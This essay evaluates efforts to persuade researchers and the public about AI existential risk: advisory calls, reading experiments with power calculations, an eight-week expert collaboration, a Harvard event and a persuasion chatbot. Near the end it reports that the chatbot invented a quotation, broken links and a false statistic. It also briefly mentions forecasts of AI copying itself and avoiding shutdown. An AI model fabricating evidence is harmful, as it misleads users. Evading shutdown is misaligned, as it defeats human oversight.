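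One reader objected that Hobbhahn's own poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes from AI more powerful than humans, which sounded like the alarmism he advised against. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did get to extinction, but usually only after covering other things. Another reader worried that leaving extinction out would preserve the misunderstandings he complained about, such as the belief that AI safety means fairness or self-driving cars. Hobbhahn answered that he advised only against starting with extinction, and that many of his conversations reached it after 30 minutes of discussion.

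Most of the field already accepts that neural networks are hard to understand, so a researcher's agreement on that point is limited evidence of Hobbhahn's success. The technical pitch may work better partly because people have to agree to less. A reading experiment in which participants are asked directly about extinction would find smaller changes in opinion, even if the text were just as persuasive as Hobbhahn.

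Most of the academics started out thinking, roughly, that AI was just a tool and that the danger lay in its misuse, for example by a government that wanted to watch its citizens. After some back-and-forth, they usually agreed that unintended harm was less crazy than it had first seemed. This is the clearest sign that interactivity helped, though the shift was modest. When a reader asked whether anyone eventually accepted that AI posed a non-negligible risk of extinction, Hobbhahn answered that this probably didn't happen in the first conversation, but that several people thought about the argument afterwards and found it more plausible over time. If people usually change their minds this slowly, asking them right after a conversation or a text would miss much of the change. But slower change is also more likely to have been caused by new AI systems rather than by the conversation or text.

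Postdoctoral researchers and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn suggested that their status depended on their existing field, that they had little reason to defer to a student, and that they had lived through earlier waves of AI hype. He warned against putting much weight on so few conversations. Among Gates's interviewees, seniority made no noticeable difference to whether they reported a lasting effect. Reluctance to defer to a student could explain the difference, since professors may have listened more patiently to Gates, a Stanford postdoc, than to Hobbhahn, a PhD student. If so, who makes the argument would matter most with senior researchers.

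Another academic, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members, recommended tailoring the argument to the listener's political values. In a comment on *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, this person reported that left-leaning colleagues responded to algorithmic bias and unemployment, libertarians to censorship and military misuse, and conservatives to extinction. This is a good way to get people interested in AI, but persuading the first two groups to worry about those issues doesn't persuade them of AI risk as defined here.

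### Fitting the next step to the person

Even academics who agreed that AI safety was a major problem and knew they could contribute rarely changed what they did. Hobbhahn thought the reasons were mostly practical. Young researchers need publications and citations, and in 2022 many of their colleagues did not consider AI safety a serious field, so dropping their current project would have meant risking their careers.

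Hobbhahn suggested problems close to what the academics already worked on. He might suggest that someone in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, study how to design the rewards or how to infer what people want from their behavior. He might suggest interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside neural networks, to someone who studied those networks. He found concrete options like these more helpful than anything else he offered. Arkose did much the same with its reading lists, experts and open grants.

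This tailors the next step, rather than the argument, to the researcher. A researcher who says "I can't publish on this" is describing a practical obstacle, not arguing that AI is safe. Finding them a publishable topic removes the obstacle without changing their beliefs. The computational neuroscientist in the 2022 interviews agreed with Gates about alignment but saw no connection to their own work. An Arkose call might have supplied a connection without changing the neuroscientist's mind about the risk. It wouldn't have addressed their other reason for waiting, which was that the danger seemed distant.

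Written resources can also help people find a next step that suits them. Arkose's website let visitors filter safety papers by topic and look up jobs, grants and supervisors. David Liu, a Cambridge PhD student who praised the personal advice on his call, said in his testimonial to Arkose that the quickstart guide had been the most useful part. A call is still better for someone who doesn't know which topic to search for, or who needs to hear from a person that the move is possible.

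A drawback of nearby problems is that people who want credit for working on safety can describe their existing research in safety terms and carry on as before. Hobbhahn saw this often and admitted to having done it himself. When he pointed it out, some people considered other options more seriously, but he expected most to make no substantial change. A survey that only asks researchers whether they now work on safety would count all of these people as working on safety.

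In a later review of his account, Hobbhahn guessed that fewer than one in ten people started spreading the message or meaningfully changed what they did. By then he was talking mainly with lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so his guess does not apply to academics. It is still similar to the 15 percent of Gates's respondents who reported a new action at work, and both figures are far below the 78 percent who told Arkose they expected to get involved sooner.

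### After Arkose

Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In May of that year, Arkose (2025) had warned that it might have to shut down. Several funders had told it that it fell just short of their standard. Arkose had estimated that a call cost about $1,000, including its other services, or about $2,500 for each person known to have reported acceleration.

Arkose had applied to every major funder of this kind of work and received little or no feedback, so it is unclear whether the funders doubted the evidence. Its best guess was that they feared a poor approach could put senior researchers off AI safety, but it stressed that this was only a guess. One commenter asked why such positive survey results had not been enough. Another thought Arkose had been doing a good job and regretted that funders hadn't explained themselves. In an earlier application, Arkose had acknowledged that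 getting senior people to change research direction after a single call might be too hard.

Other organizations have continued to talk with people one-on-one. Successif advises mid-career and senior professionals who want to move into work on problems such as AI safety. By mid-2025, it had held more than 400 sessions with over 200 people, and it said its practices had helped most of them make the move. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* advertises for up to three more advisors to hold weekly conversations, now largely about AI safety. Kasewa, an advisor there who has talked with about 1,400 people, often starts by asking about their current job and what they do in it. All these people came for career help, which someone who doubts AI risk has little reason to seek from these organizations.

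FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Gates joined after Arkose, brings researchers together at workshops. More than 200 people attended the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, and one participant wrote in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that they had three or four scheduled one-on-one meetings a day. The participant was already on an AI safety fellowship, and only about 15 percent of the fellows who applied to the workshop got in. FAR.AI's *Events* page includes praise from well-known researchers but no figures on changes in attendees' beliefs or careers.

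Praxis may be the closest successor to Arkose's cold emails, although it recruits champion debaters instead of machine learning researchers. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) describes how the organizers picked debaters from competition results, invited them to two days of talks and discussions, and helped those who were interested apply for positions. The post recommends the same approach for mathematicians and physicists but gives no results.

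Money may be less of an obstacle for the next attempt. EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker, is launching a fund for work on transformative AI, betting that a lot of donations will soon arrive and that there aren't enough organizations to use them. A program with more applicants than it can advise could measure the effect of its calls at almost no cost. It could draw lots to decide who gets a call now and who waits six months, then ask both groups what they believe and what they are working on before the second group gets its calls.

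## Experiments that gave researchers texts to read

Arkose's staff and Hobbhahn could change their pitch when someone raised an objection, but a writer has to choose the words in advance. Gates and Burns wanted to know which existing texts researchers would respond to well. In a small pilot in 2022, they asked 28 authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to go through eight introductions to AI safety, some of them recorded talks with transcripts. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

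The researchers gave their highest ratings to "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates's own talk about the 97 interviews came second. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power came last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. On the whole, they preferred technical pieces by people in their own field.

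Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any of the pieces had changed the readers' minds, and the ratings don't measure this. Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk, while Carlsmith's talk is almost entirely about it. As with Hobbhahn's technical pitch, the ranking may partly reflect how little readers had to accept in each piece. The readers also saw all eight pieces in a set order, so the earlier ones could have influenced their opinions of the later ones.

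In their comments, readers complained about speculation, philosophical argument and an emphasis on fear. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers. Someone who heard "this is speculative" in a conversation could have asked which step seemed speculative, then described an experiment on that step or admitted that nobody had run one. The eight pieces were fixed texts, so they couldn't be adapted to a reader's objection. But a second text could supply missing evidence about as well as a conversation, and a reader who dislikes any talk of extinction may dislike it just as much from a friendly interviewer.

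### Field's reading experiment

Field did measure beliefs. Of the roughly 1,090 people who got an email about the survey, most had published at NeurIPS and about 100 were PhD students in machine learning. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, read a passage that took less than five minutes, and rated the same statements again. Survey software picked one of four passages at random for each person:

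- *"Of Myths and Moonshine"*, by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and the author of a leading textbook. It summarizes the worry about badly chosen objectives. Gates and Burns had used the same essay, which came out in the middle of their ranking.
- *"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"*, by Bill Joy, a well-known warning about technology that mostly concerns technologies other than AI.
- *"Situational Awareness"*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future.
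- *"A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI"*, a WIRED article by Will Knight. It doesn't mention human-level AI or extinction, and Field used it as the baseline.

Some of the nine statements were about AI risk itself, such as whether people overstate catastrophic risks and whether technical researchers should be concerned about them. Others were about whether human-level AI is too far away to worry about, whether current methods can produce it, and whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. One was about whether AIs might have welfare that people should care about, a view that none of the passages was written to support.

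After reading, people agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. The three warnings were meant to produce both shifts, but the shifts were too small for Field to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, though not by a significant margin, and no passage clearly changed beliefs more than the others. This is a good reason not to treat the ratings in the 2022 pilot as a measure of persuasion.

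The WIRED article used as the control is about keeping people from misusing AI, so it could have made some readers more worried about AI and reassured others that a fix was coming. The comparison shows whether Russell's essay had more effect than a news story about AI, which is a harder test than whether it had any effect. An article on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have been a better control.

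### What readers objected to

Field also asked people what they found most implausible or problematic about the passage, and published four of the answers. One reader saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two objected to extrapolation. One of them compared the passage to the argument that computers will match human intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. The other pointed out that a trend can't continue forever, since chip components shrinking at their historical rate would eventually be smaller than physics allows.

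A persuader in the room could have agreed that the trend must end somewhere and asked whether it would end before or after AI systems became dangerous. The reader might have had a good answer, and the persuader might have learned something. Because the reader had only the text, the discussion ended with the objection. However, two of the four readers made nearly the same objection, which is a common one, so a later version of the text could answer it.

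The fourth reader complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions on AI while enemy nations pulled ahead. Someone could object to that policy and still think AI might cause human extinction, so even a perfect reply might not have changed the reader's rating of the risk.

Four selected answers can't show how common any of these objections were. The question also invited criticism from everyone, including readers who found the passage convincing.

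### The smallest effect the experiment could detect

Field thought the small shifts were consistent with researchers having settled worldviews that resist argument. How well the results support this interpretation depends partly on how large a shift the experiment could have detected.

Two groups' average answers will differ a little by chance, even if both groups read the same text. With n people in each group, the typical size of this difference (its standard error) is √(2/n) standard deviations of individual answers. Researchers usually call a difference significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only one time in twenty.

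A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, since luck makes the observed difference too small as often as too large. For the test to succeed 80 percent of the time, which is the usual target, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. So the minimum detectable effect is

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), or about 4/√n.

Turning the formula around gives the number of people needed in each group:

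n = 16/d².

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended that statisticians memorize this version and found it accurate for groups of more than about 20 people. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the derivation.

Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading. If they were spread evenly over the four passages, each group had about 22 people, and the minimum detectable effect was 4/√22, or a d of about 0.85. Responses to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, so for a difference to be detectable, readers of Russell's essay would have had to be, on average, a full point more concerned on the five-point scale than readers of the WIRED article.

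An effect of 0.85 standard deviations was barely possible on the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because the average before reading was already 3.92 out of 5. A passage would have had to raise it to almost 4.9, with nearly everyone in the group choosing "strongly agree". The safety researchers' average could rise even less, since it started at 4.71.

This calculation understates Field's ability to detect an effect, because it uses only the answers people gave after reading. Most of the spread in those answers comes from differences that existed before anyone read anything, and the first set of ratings can be used to adjust for them. According to *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, the adjustment multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and second answers.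 A correlation of 0.8 seems reasonable for people who rate the same statement twice within 15 minutes. The multiplier is then 0.36, and the minimum detectable effect falls from 0.85 to about 0.5.

| True effect (d) | People needed per group, using only the final answers | People needed per group, adjusting for first answers (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 22 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 144 |
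| 0.08 | 2,500 | 900 |

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that the formula is less exact for small groups, so the smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low. Combining the readers of all three warnings into one group of 65 would still have left a minimum detectable effect of about 0.4 after adjusting for first answers, because the WIRED group would have remained at 22 people.

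The weak result probably wasn't mainly caused by people repeating their first answers to be consistent. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* found that repeating questions made survey experiments much more precise and introduced little or no bias. Researchers who pride themselves on having thought things through may, however, be more attached to their first answers than the average survey participant.

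### How much persuasion the experiment could have missed

An effect of d = 0.5 would be large for a five-minute read. It would mean that readers moved an average of 0.6 points further towards concern than people who read about something else. A real effect of ordinary size could easily have gone unnoticed.

The experiment could have failed to detect even a fair number of conversions. The 43 percent of participants who called catastrophic risks overstated at the start would be nine or ten people in a group of 22. If a passage moved half of them from "agree" to "disagree" and left everyone else unchanged, the group's average would fall by only about 0.4 points, and the experiment would have at best an even chance of finding a significant difference.

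The same test might also have missed the effect of Gates's interviews. If the 51 percent who reported a lasting effect had all moved one step towards concern and nobody else had moved, the average would have risen by about half a point, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.43. An experiment with 22 people per group would miss an effect of that size about 70 percent of the time if it compared only final answers, and at least a third of the time if it adjusted for initial answers. So the 51 percent and Field's null result could both be accurate even if interviews and passages persuade researchers equally well.

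The null result makes very large effects unlikely. If reading Russell for five minutes typically moved researchers by a whole step, Field would probably have detected it. The result is also evidence against the hope that most skeptics had simply never seen the argument and would be persuaded on first reading it. But smaller effects remain possible, including some that would matter a good deal if an essay reached thousands of researchers.

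A larger experiment would not be especially difficult. It would need two groups of 144 people to detect an effect of 0.2 after adjusting for first answers. Recruiting them would take about 3,600 emails at the completion rate of Field's survey. Arkose held more than twice the number of calls needed for a conversation group of that size.

An effect of 0.08 is much harder to detect. A field experiment found an effect of about this size for deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judgment and exchange personal stories. Detecting it would take 2,500 researchers in each group, or 900 with the adjustment. Even with 900 per group, the study would require more than 22,000 emails, slightly more than the number of people invited to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If a short text's true effect on researchers is this small, nobody is likely to measure it well.

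Twenty-four people stopped before or during the reading, and they may have differed from those who continued. A researcher who found Aschenbrenner's scenario ridiculous could have closed the survey without rating anything again. If skeptics dropped out this way, the remaining readers would be more receptive, and the passage would look more persuasive than it was. This would also undermine the comparison between passages, because random assignment keeps the groups similar only if roughly the same kinds of people drop out of each.

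The passages were not ideal either. Only Russell's was the kind of piece suggested by the 2022 pilot, a short argument by a respected AI researcher. Joy's was mostly about something else, and readers attacked the kind of extrapolation that Aschenbrenner relies on. Nobody read a technical paper or a text that went through the usual objections one by one. Field also didn't contact people again, so a reader who dismissed the argument at first and came back to it a month later would count as unmoved. Hobbhahn thought several of the academics he spoke to had changed their minds in this way.

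### Do researchers have worldviews that resist argument?

Field divides the experts into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off, and considers the risks overstated. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own. If a researcher's answers all follow from one of these views, a passage that argues against a single belief will leave the rest of the view unchanged, and the researcher may soon return to that belief.

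There is some evidence for the two camps. People who wanted human-level AI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always just turn off misbehaving AIs, while people who never wanted it built gave 1.8, though the second group was only about 7 percent of the sample. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one person named the belief that AIs can be turned off, and another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans. These two people would probably disagree about what makes a good introductory essay.

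But most of the answers are only loosely connected. People who thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation 0.33) and less likely to say that researchers should be concerned (correlation −0.24). These correlations account for about 11 percent and 6 percent of the variation in answers, respectively. If researchers reasoned from one of two coherent pictures, it should have been easier to predict one answer from another. Many probably hold a mixture of views, including some they had not thought about much before the survey.

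The worldview explanation also fits poorly with Field's other suggestion, that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Both could be partly true, since a five-minute passage may be too short to teach an unfamiliar idea. In that case, the obvious next step is to try a longer text, and the null result provides little evidence about whether that would work.

If the worldview explanation is right, committed skeptics should change their views less than undecided researchers who read the same passage. Field's experiment had nine or ten skeptics in each group, far too few to test this. Weak passages, skimming, or a real but modest effect could also explain the small shifts. For now, resistance is a plausible guess, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer it to the other explanations.

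### A sentence that did change researchers' answers

The most comparable experiment on AI researchers found a very large effect, but the effect did not come from persuading anyone that AI is dangerous. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults. In May 2024, they asked participants to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Participants rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

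One group got no further information. A second group read that the company had no safeguards or norms to reduce the chance of the AI having painful experiences, and a third read that it had safeguards. About 160 researchers in each group gave a rating, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.3, much smaller than in Field's experiment.

Average support among the researchers was 0.52 with no further information and −0.60 when they read that there were no safeguards, an effect size (d) of about 0.93. The share who supported the project fell from 54 percent to 22 percent. Average support among the American adults also fell, from 0.04 to −0.70.

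A single sentence moved researchers by more than a point on a five-point scale, but it did so by changing the project they were judging. A researcher could oppose the company without safeguards while keeping every belief they had before the survey. Persuading readers of AI risk is harder, because they have to change their minds about the real world.

The third group's answers fit this reading. Researchers who read that safeguards were in place gave an average of 0.54, almost the same as those who read nothing about safeguards. Perhaps many had already assumed that a company in this position would take precautions, so the safeguards gave them no new reason to support the project. A similar assumption could weaken an essay on AI risk. A description of what an untested system might do will not much worry a researcher who assumes that engineers will test advanced systems properly. The author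 would first have to show that the testing might fail.

Many AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey noticed one sentence about safeguards, which makes it less likely that Field's result is explained by researchers clicking through surveys without taking in what they read. They might not read an essay excerpt as carefully, though, since the sentence took a few seconds to read and Field's passages took several minutes.

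No later experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers to read arguments for AI risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design with the general public. It mainly tests whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, but one group reads a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks to society. A packet gives an argument more room than a single excerpt, so a similar test with machine learning researchers would be worthwhile, using technical articles instead of news features and enough readers to detect a modest effect.

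## Longer discussions of AI risk: an expert collaboration, a public event and a chatbot

Field's readers had less than five minutes with the case for AI risk and nobody to discuss it with. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, paid 11 people who doubted the case and 11 who believed it to exchange arguments for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

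### Eight weeks of argument

The project responded to criticism of a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022, which rewarded people for persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. AI experts gave much higher chances of extinction from AI than superforecasters did, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and neither group persuaded the other much. Critics said the superforecasters had spent too little time on the arguments, or had never met anyone who could make them well.

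The institute picked 11 people from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. To find them, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the project.

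The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the collaboration, about a hundred times the length of one of Gates's interviews, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

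| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

(One more skeptic's estimate rose, but only to correct a typo.)

Each median moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting value, but the skeptics' median would still have had to rise more than 160-fold to reach the concerned group's final figure. The skeptics' mean fell, so there was no general drift towards concern.

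Argument probably didn't cause all of the changes in participants' estimates either. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the reaction of governments and the public. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and that could well have come from a discussion. The study had no control group of similar people who followed the news for eight weeks without talking to the other side.

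The skeptics were also unusually hard to persuade. Gates's interviewees were mostly sociable volunteers who had thought little about the distant future. The institute chose people who had kept their estimates below 1 percent through months of a tournament with many arguments about AI. We would expect them to change their minds less than a typical machine learning researcher would, whatever the format. Still, they had ample opportunity to raise objections and hear replies, and they continued to disagree.

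### What they still disagreed about

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. After the project, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

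This argument reverses the skeptics' reasoning. They thought of extinction as the end of a long chain of events. For example, someone might have to build a superintelligent AI, which would then have to develop goals that call for killing people, escape control, and succeed in killing everyone. If each step has a 30 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8 percent.

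The concerned group thought humanity would survive only if many things all went right. Suppose researchers have to solve alignment, companies have to use the solution, and governments have to stop anyone who doesn't. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success, humanity has a 34 percent chance of surviving (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Answering one objection changes only one link in the argument. Persuading the skeptic in this example to double one of the four numbers would be impressive for a single conversation, but it would raise the final estimate only from 0.8 to 1.6 percent. The skeptic would remain skeptical despite conceding a major point.

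The two groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group thought history was a poor guide to something as new as an AI smarter than people.

Many skeptics said they would respond to a demonstration. The most useful question the participants found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If so, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave this only a 1 percent chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance, and would lower their estimate of the risk by about two percentage points if it didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues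 calculated that learning the answer would close about 5 percent of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, mainly because the concerned participant would probably become less worried.

Neither a conversation nor a text can produce such a demonstration.

The source of an opinion mattered too. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25 to 6 percent. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. The institute thinks participants took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. This fits Gates's belief that a persuader should belong to the listener's community to some extent.

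The skeptics were less dismissive than their headline estimates suggest. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90 percent, slightly above the concerned group's 88 percent. They gave a 30 percent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, compared with 40 percent for the concerned group. Eight of the 11 skeptics gave a date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, though the group's median was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

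The institute's definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. It excluded a future in which AI permanently took control but left a large population alive, although that could count as AI risk in the sense used here. One skeptic said that even a 1 percent risk was high. Someone like that may already believe that AI poses a serious risk, and mostly disagrees about its size and timing.

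### Arguing with someone and persuading them

Nobody recorded whether the 97 interviews changed Gates's own estimate of the risk. In the institute's project, both sides could be wrong, and the concerned group's median estimate fell by five percentage points. That drop would be a failure if the only aim were to raise concern.

People may also be less willing to concede points when both sides are arguing. The participants knew which camp they belonged to, and people on their own side could read what they posted. A researcher alone with a friendly interviewer can say "good point" without letting anyone down. The institute didn't compare its format with private, one-sided conversations, so this is a guess. If it's right, it would help explain why Hobbhahn had more success with academics once he stopped trying to win.

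Other scholars have had somewhat more success with adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a question that divides them. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of those who had tried it said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. These are self-reports, and few people abandoned their original theory. But some of these scholars could run studies together to see when each side's intuition held up, whereas most of the questions about AI won't have answers until 2030.

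### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers may be easier to persuade than experienced forecasters. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

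About 180 people attended, and 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. They chose from seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50 to 70 percent is a move of only one range. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered them, and 54 did not change them.

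| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

The pattern supports Field's suggestion that some doubt comes from unfamiliarity. The groups' initial estimates were similar, so starting near the top of the scale doesn't explain why the experts' answers stayed the same.

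However, we can learn little about expert skeptics from the ten "experts". They rated their own familiarity with arguments about AI risk, which doesn't require any knowledge of machine learning, and on average they weren't skeptics. Even if they had been as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would have been about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten did. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had learned nothing from an hour of arguments may have been more inclined to tick "expert level".

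The lack of a control group is less serious here than in Gates's interviews, because the Harvard audience answered again the same evening. But demand effects are still likely, and anonymity would have reduced but not removed them. Surveying a second audience before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change when people repeat a survey, but not how much people wanted to please Soares. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if unimpressed people were more likely to leave or ignore the second, the average rise is too high.

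The event also doesn't show what conversation adds to text. Most of the audience could only listen, because 13 minutes allows for few questions. Kestin's part was like a two-person performance of an essay that answers common objections one by one. The audience was also self-selected, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The talk somewhat increased their existing worry, at least until the end of the evening.

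### A chatbot for counterarguments

A chatbot can let every person in an audience argue back. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, had noticed that he could usually tell from people's questions about AI risk which part of the argument they were missing, and then supply it. *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) presented a chatbot built to do the same when users type in a question or counterargument. (The title is slang for persuading people that AI threatens human existence.) The chatbot draws on about 290,000 tokens (roughly 200,000 words) of material on AI safety, according to the project's page on Manifund, a fundraising site.

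The chatbot tailors its replies to the objection a user has stated, and it asks for the user's age and profession to choose a suitable explanation.

After a reply, users could rate how helpful it was from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The AI Safety and Governance Fund concluded on its home page that users had moved nearly halfway to changing their minds completely.

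The ratings don't support that conclusion, because the scale measures helpfulness at the low end and persuasion at the high end. A skeptic who found the answer clear but remained unconvinced might reasonably choose 5. One person who chose 0 explained that they had already been convinced. Samin found it suspicious that some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, since their minds had presumably not changed. He also worried that the people who left ratings might not represent everyone who used the chatbot.

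Five days after the announcement, Samin added that people who had arrived through advertisements gave a noticeably higher average rating and the same median. The average for all users had fallen since he posted about the chatbot on a forum where many readers already worried about AI. The people who came through advertisements are a better sample, but they answered the same question. The fund's later page, AIGSI × AISGF, still uses the rating scale and repeats the claim that users moved nearly halfway.

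In the LessWrong discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a commenter suggested a better test. The commenter's team had asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they read an op-ed or watched a video. The team counted someone as converted if AI appeared on the list for the first time or moved up. The commenter recalled that conversion rates were usually between 30 and 65 percent.

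Static material produced rates both above and below the 51 percent in Gates's follow-up. The comparison isn't fair, because someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction. But it shows that the choice of question can easily make a text look as persuasive as an interview.

The chatbot didn't always address what a person cared about, even though they could reply to it. Some users complained about long blocks of text, and one asked a single question and got answers to three. Another told it that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded and should stop, but the chatbot kept arguing that all six were loaded. A good human persuader would have accepted the agreement and moved on.

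Several commenters thought the chatbot should start by asking people what they believed. Samin answered that users usually stated their objections anyway, and that telling visitors the site cared about their opinions would be misleading. A developer of a similar chatbot said it was hard to make these systems curious about a user's views without also making them too agreeable.

### Persuasion and truth

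When a user called titotal asked Samin's chatbot about expert opinion, it gave links that did not work, an invented quotation, and a figure of 69 percent that was not in the paper it cited. titotal called the chatbot a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the site carried a warning about made-up links, that the false figure was close to real ones, and that the chatbot had denied in the same conversation that an overwhelming majority of researchers expected extinction. He said that the problem rarely came up because most conversations were about arguments.

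Nobody had programmed the chatbot to lie, which matters, but a user who believes a false statistic is still misinformed. False statistics could also keep the chatbot from persuading machine learning researchers, who asked for empirical evidence in Gates and Burns's pilot and can check citations.

Ian Turner raised a more general objection in the same discussion, asking whether someone could build such a tool for any belief, including the belief that vaccines are dangerous. Samin said the chatbot's success depended on being right, because it made valid arguments. But he was concerned that someone could change its instructions to make it argue for anything, so he shared them only with a few organizations he trusted.

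These two answers are hard to reconcile. If a few changes would make the chatbot persuasive about falsehoods, its persuasiveness is poor evidence that it is right about AI. One commenter defended the tool on the grounds that almost anything useful can be misused, and that a method may still work better for true claims than for false ones. That is possible, but ratings from one side can't show it. Another commenter proposed testing how well language models persuade people that AI is *not* a major risk.

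Trials on other subjects give some reason for doubt. AIhub reports that chatbots moved American voters towards whichever presidential candidate they argued for. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that fact-heavy arguments persuaded best but tended to be less accurate.

The objection applies just as much to people. An interviewer as friendly and well prepared as Gates could probably have persuaded some of the same researchers that AI risk is nonsense. A high rate of changed minds shows that a method persuades its audience, but people have to judge the argument separately.

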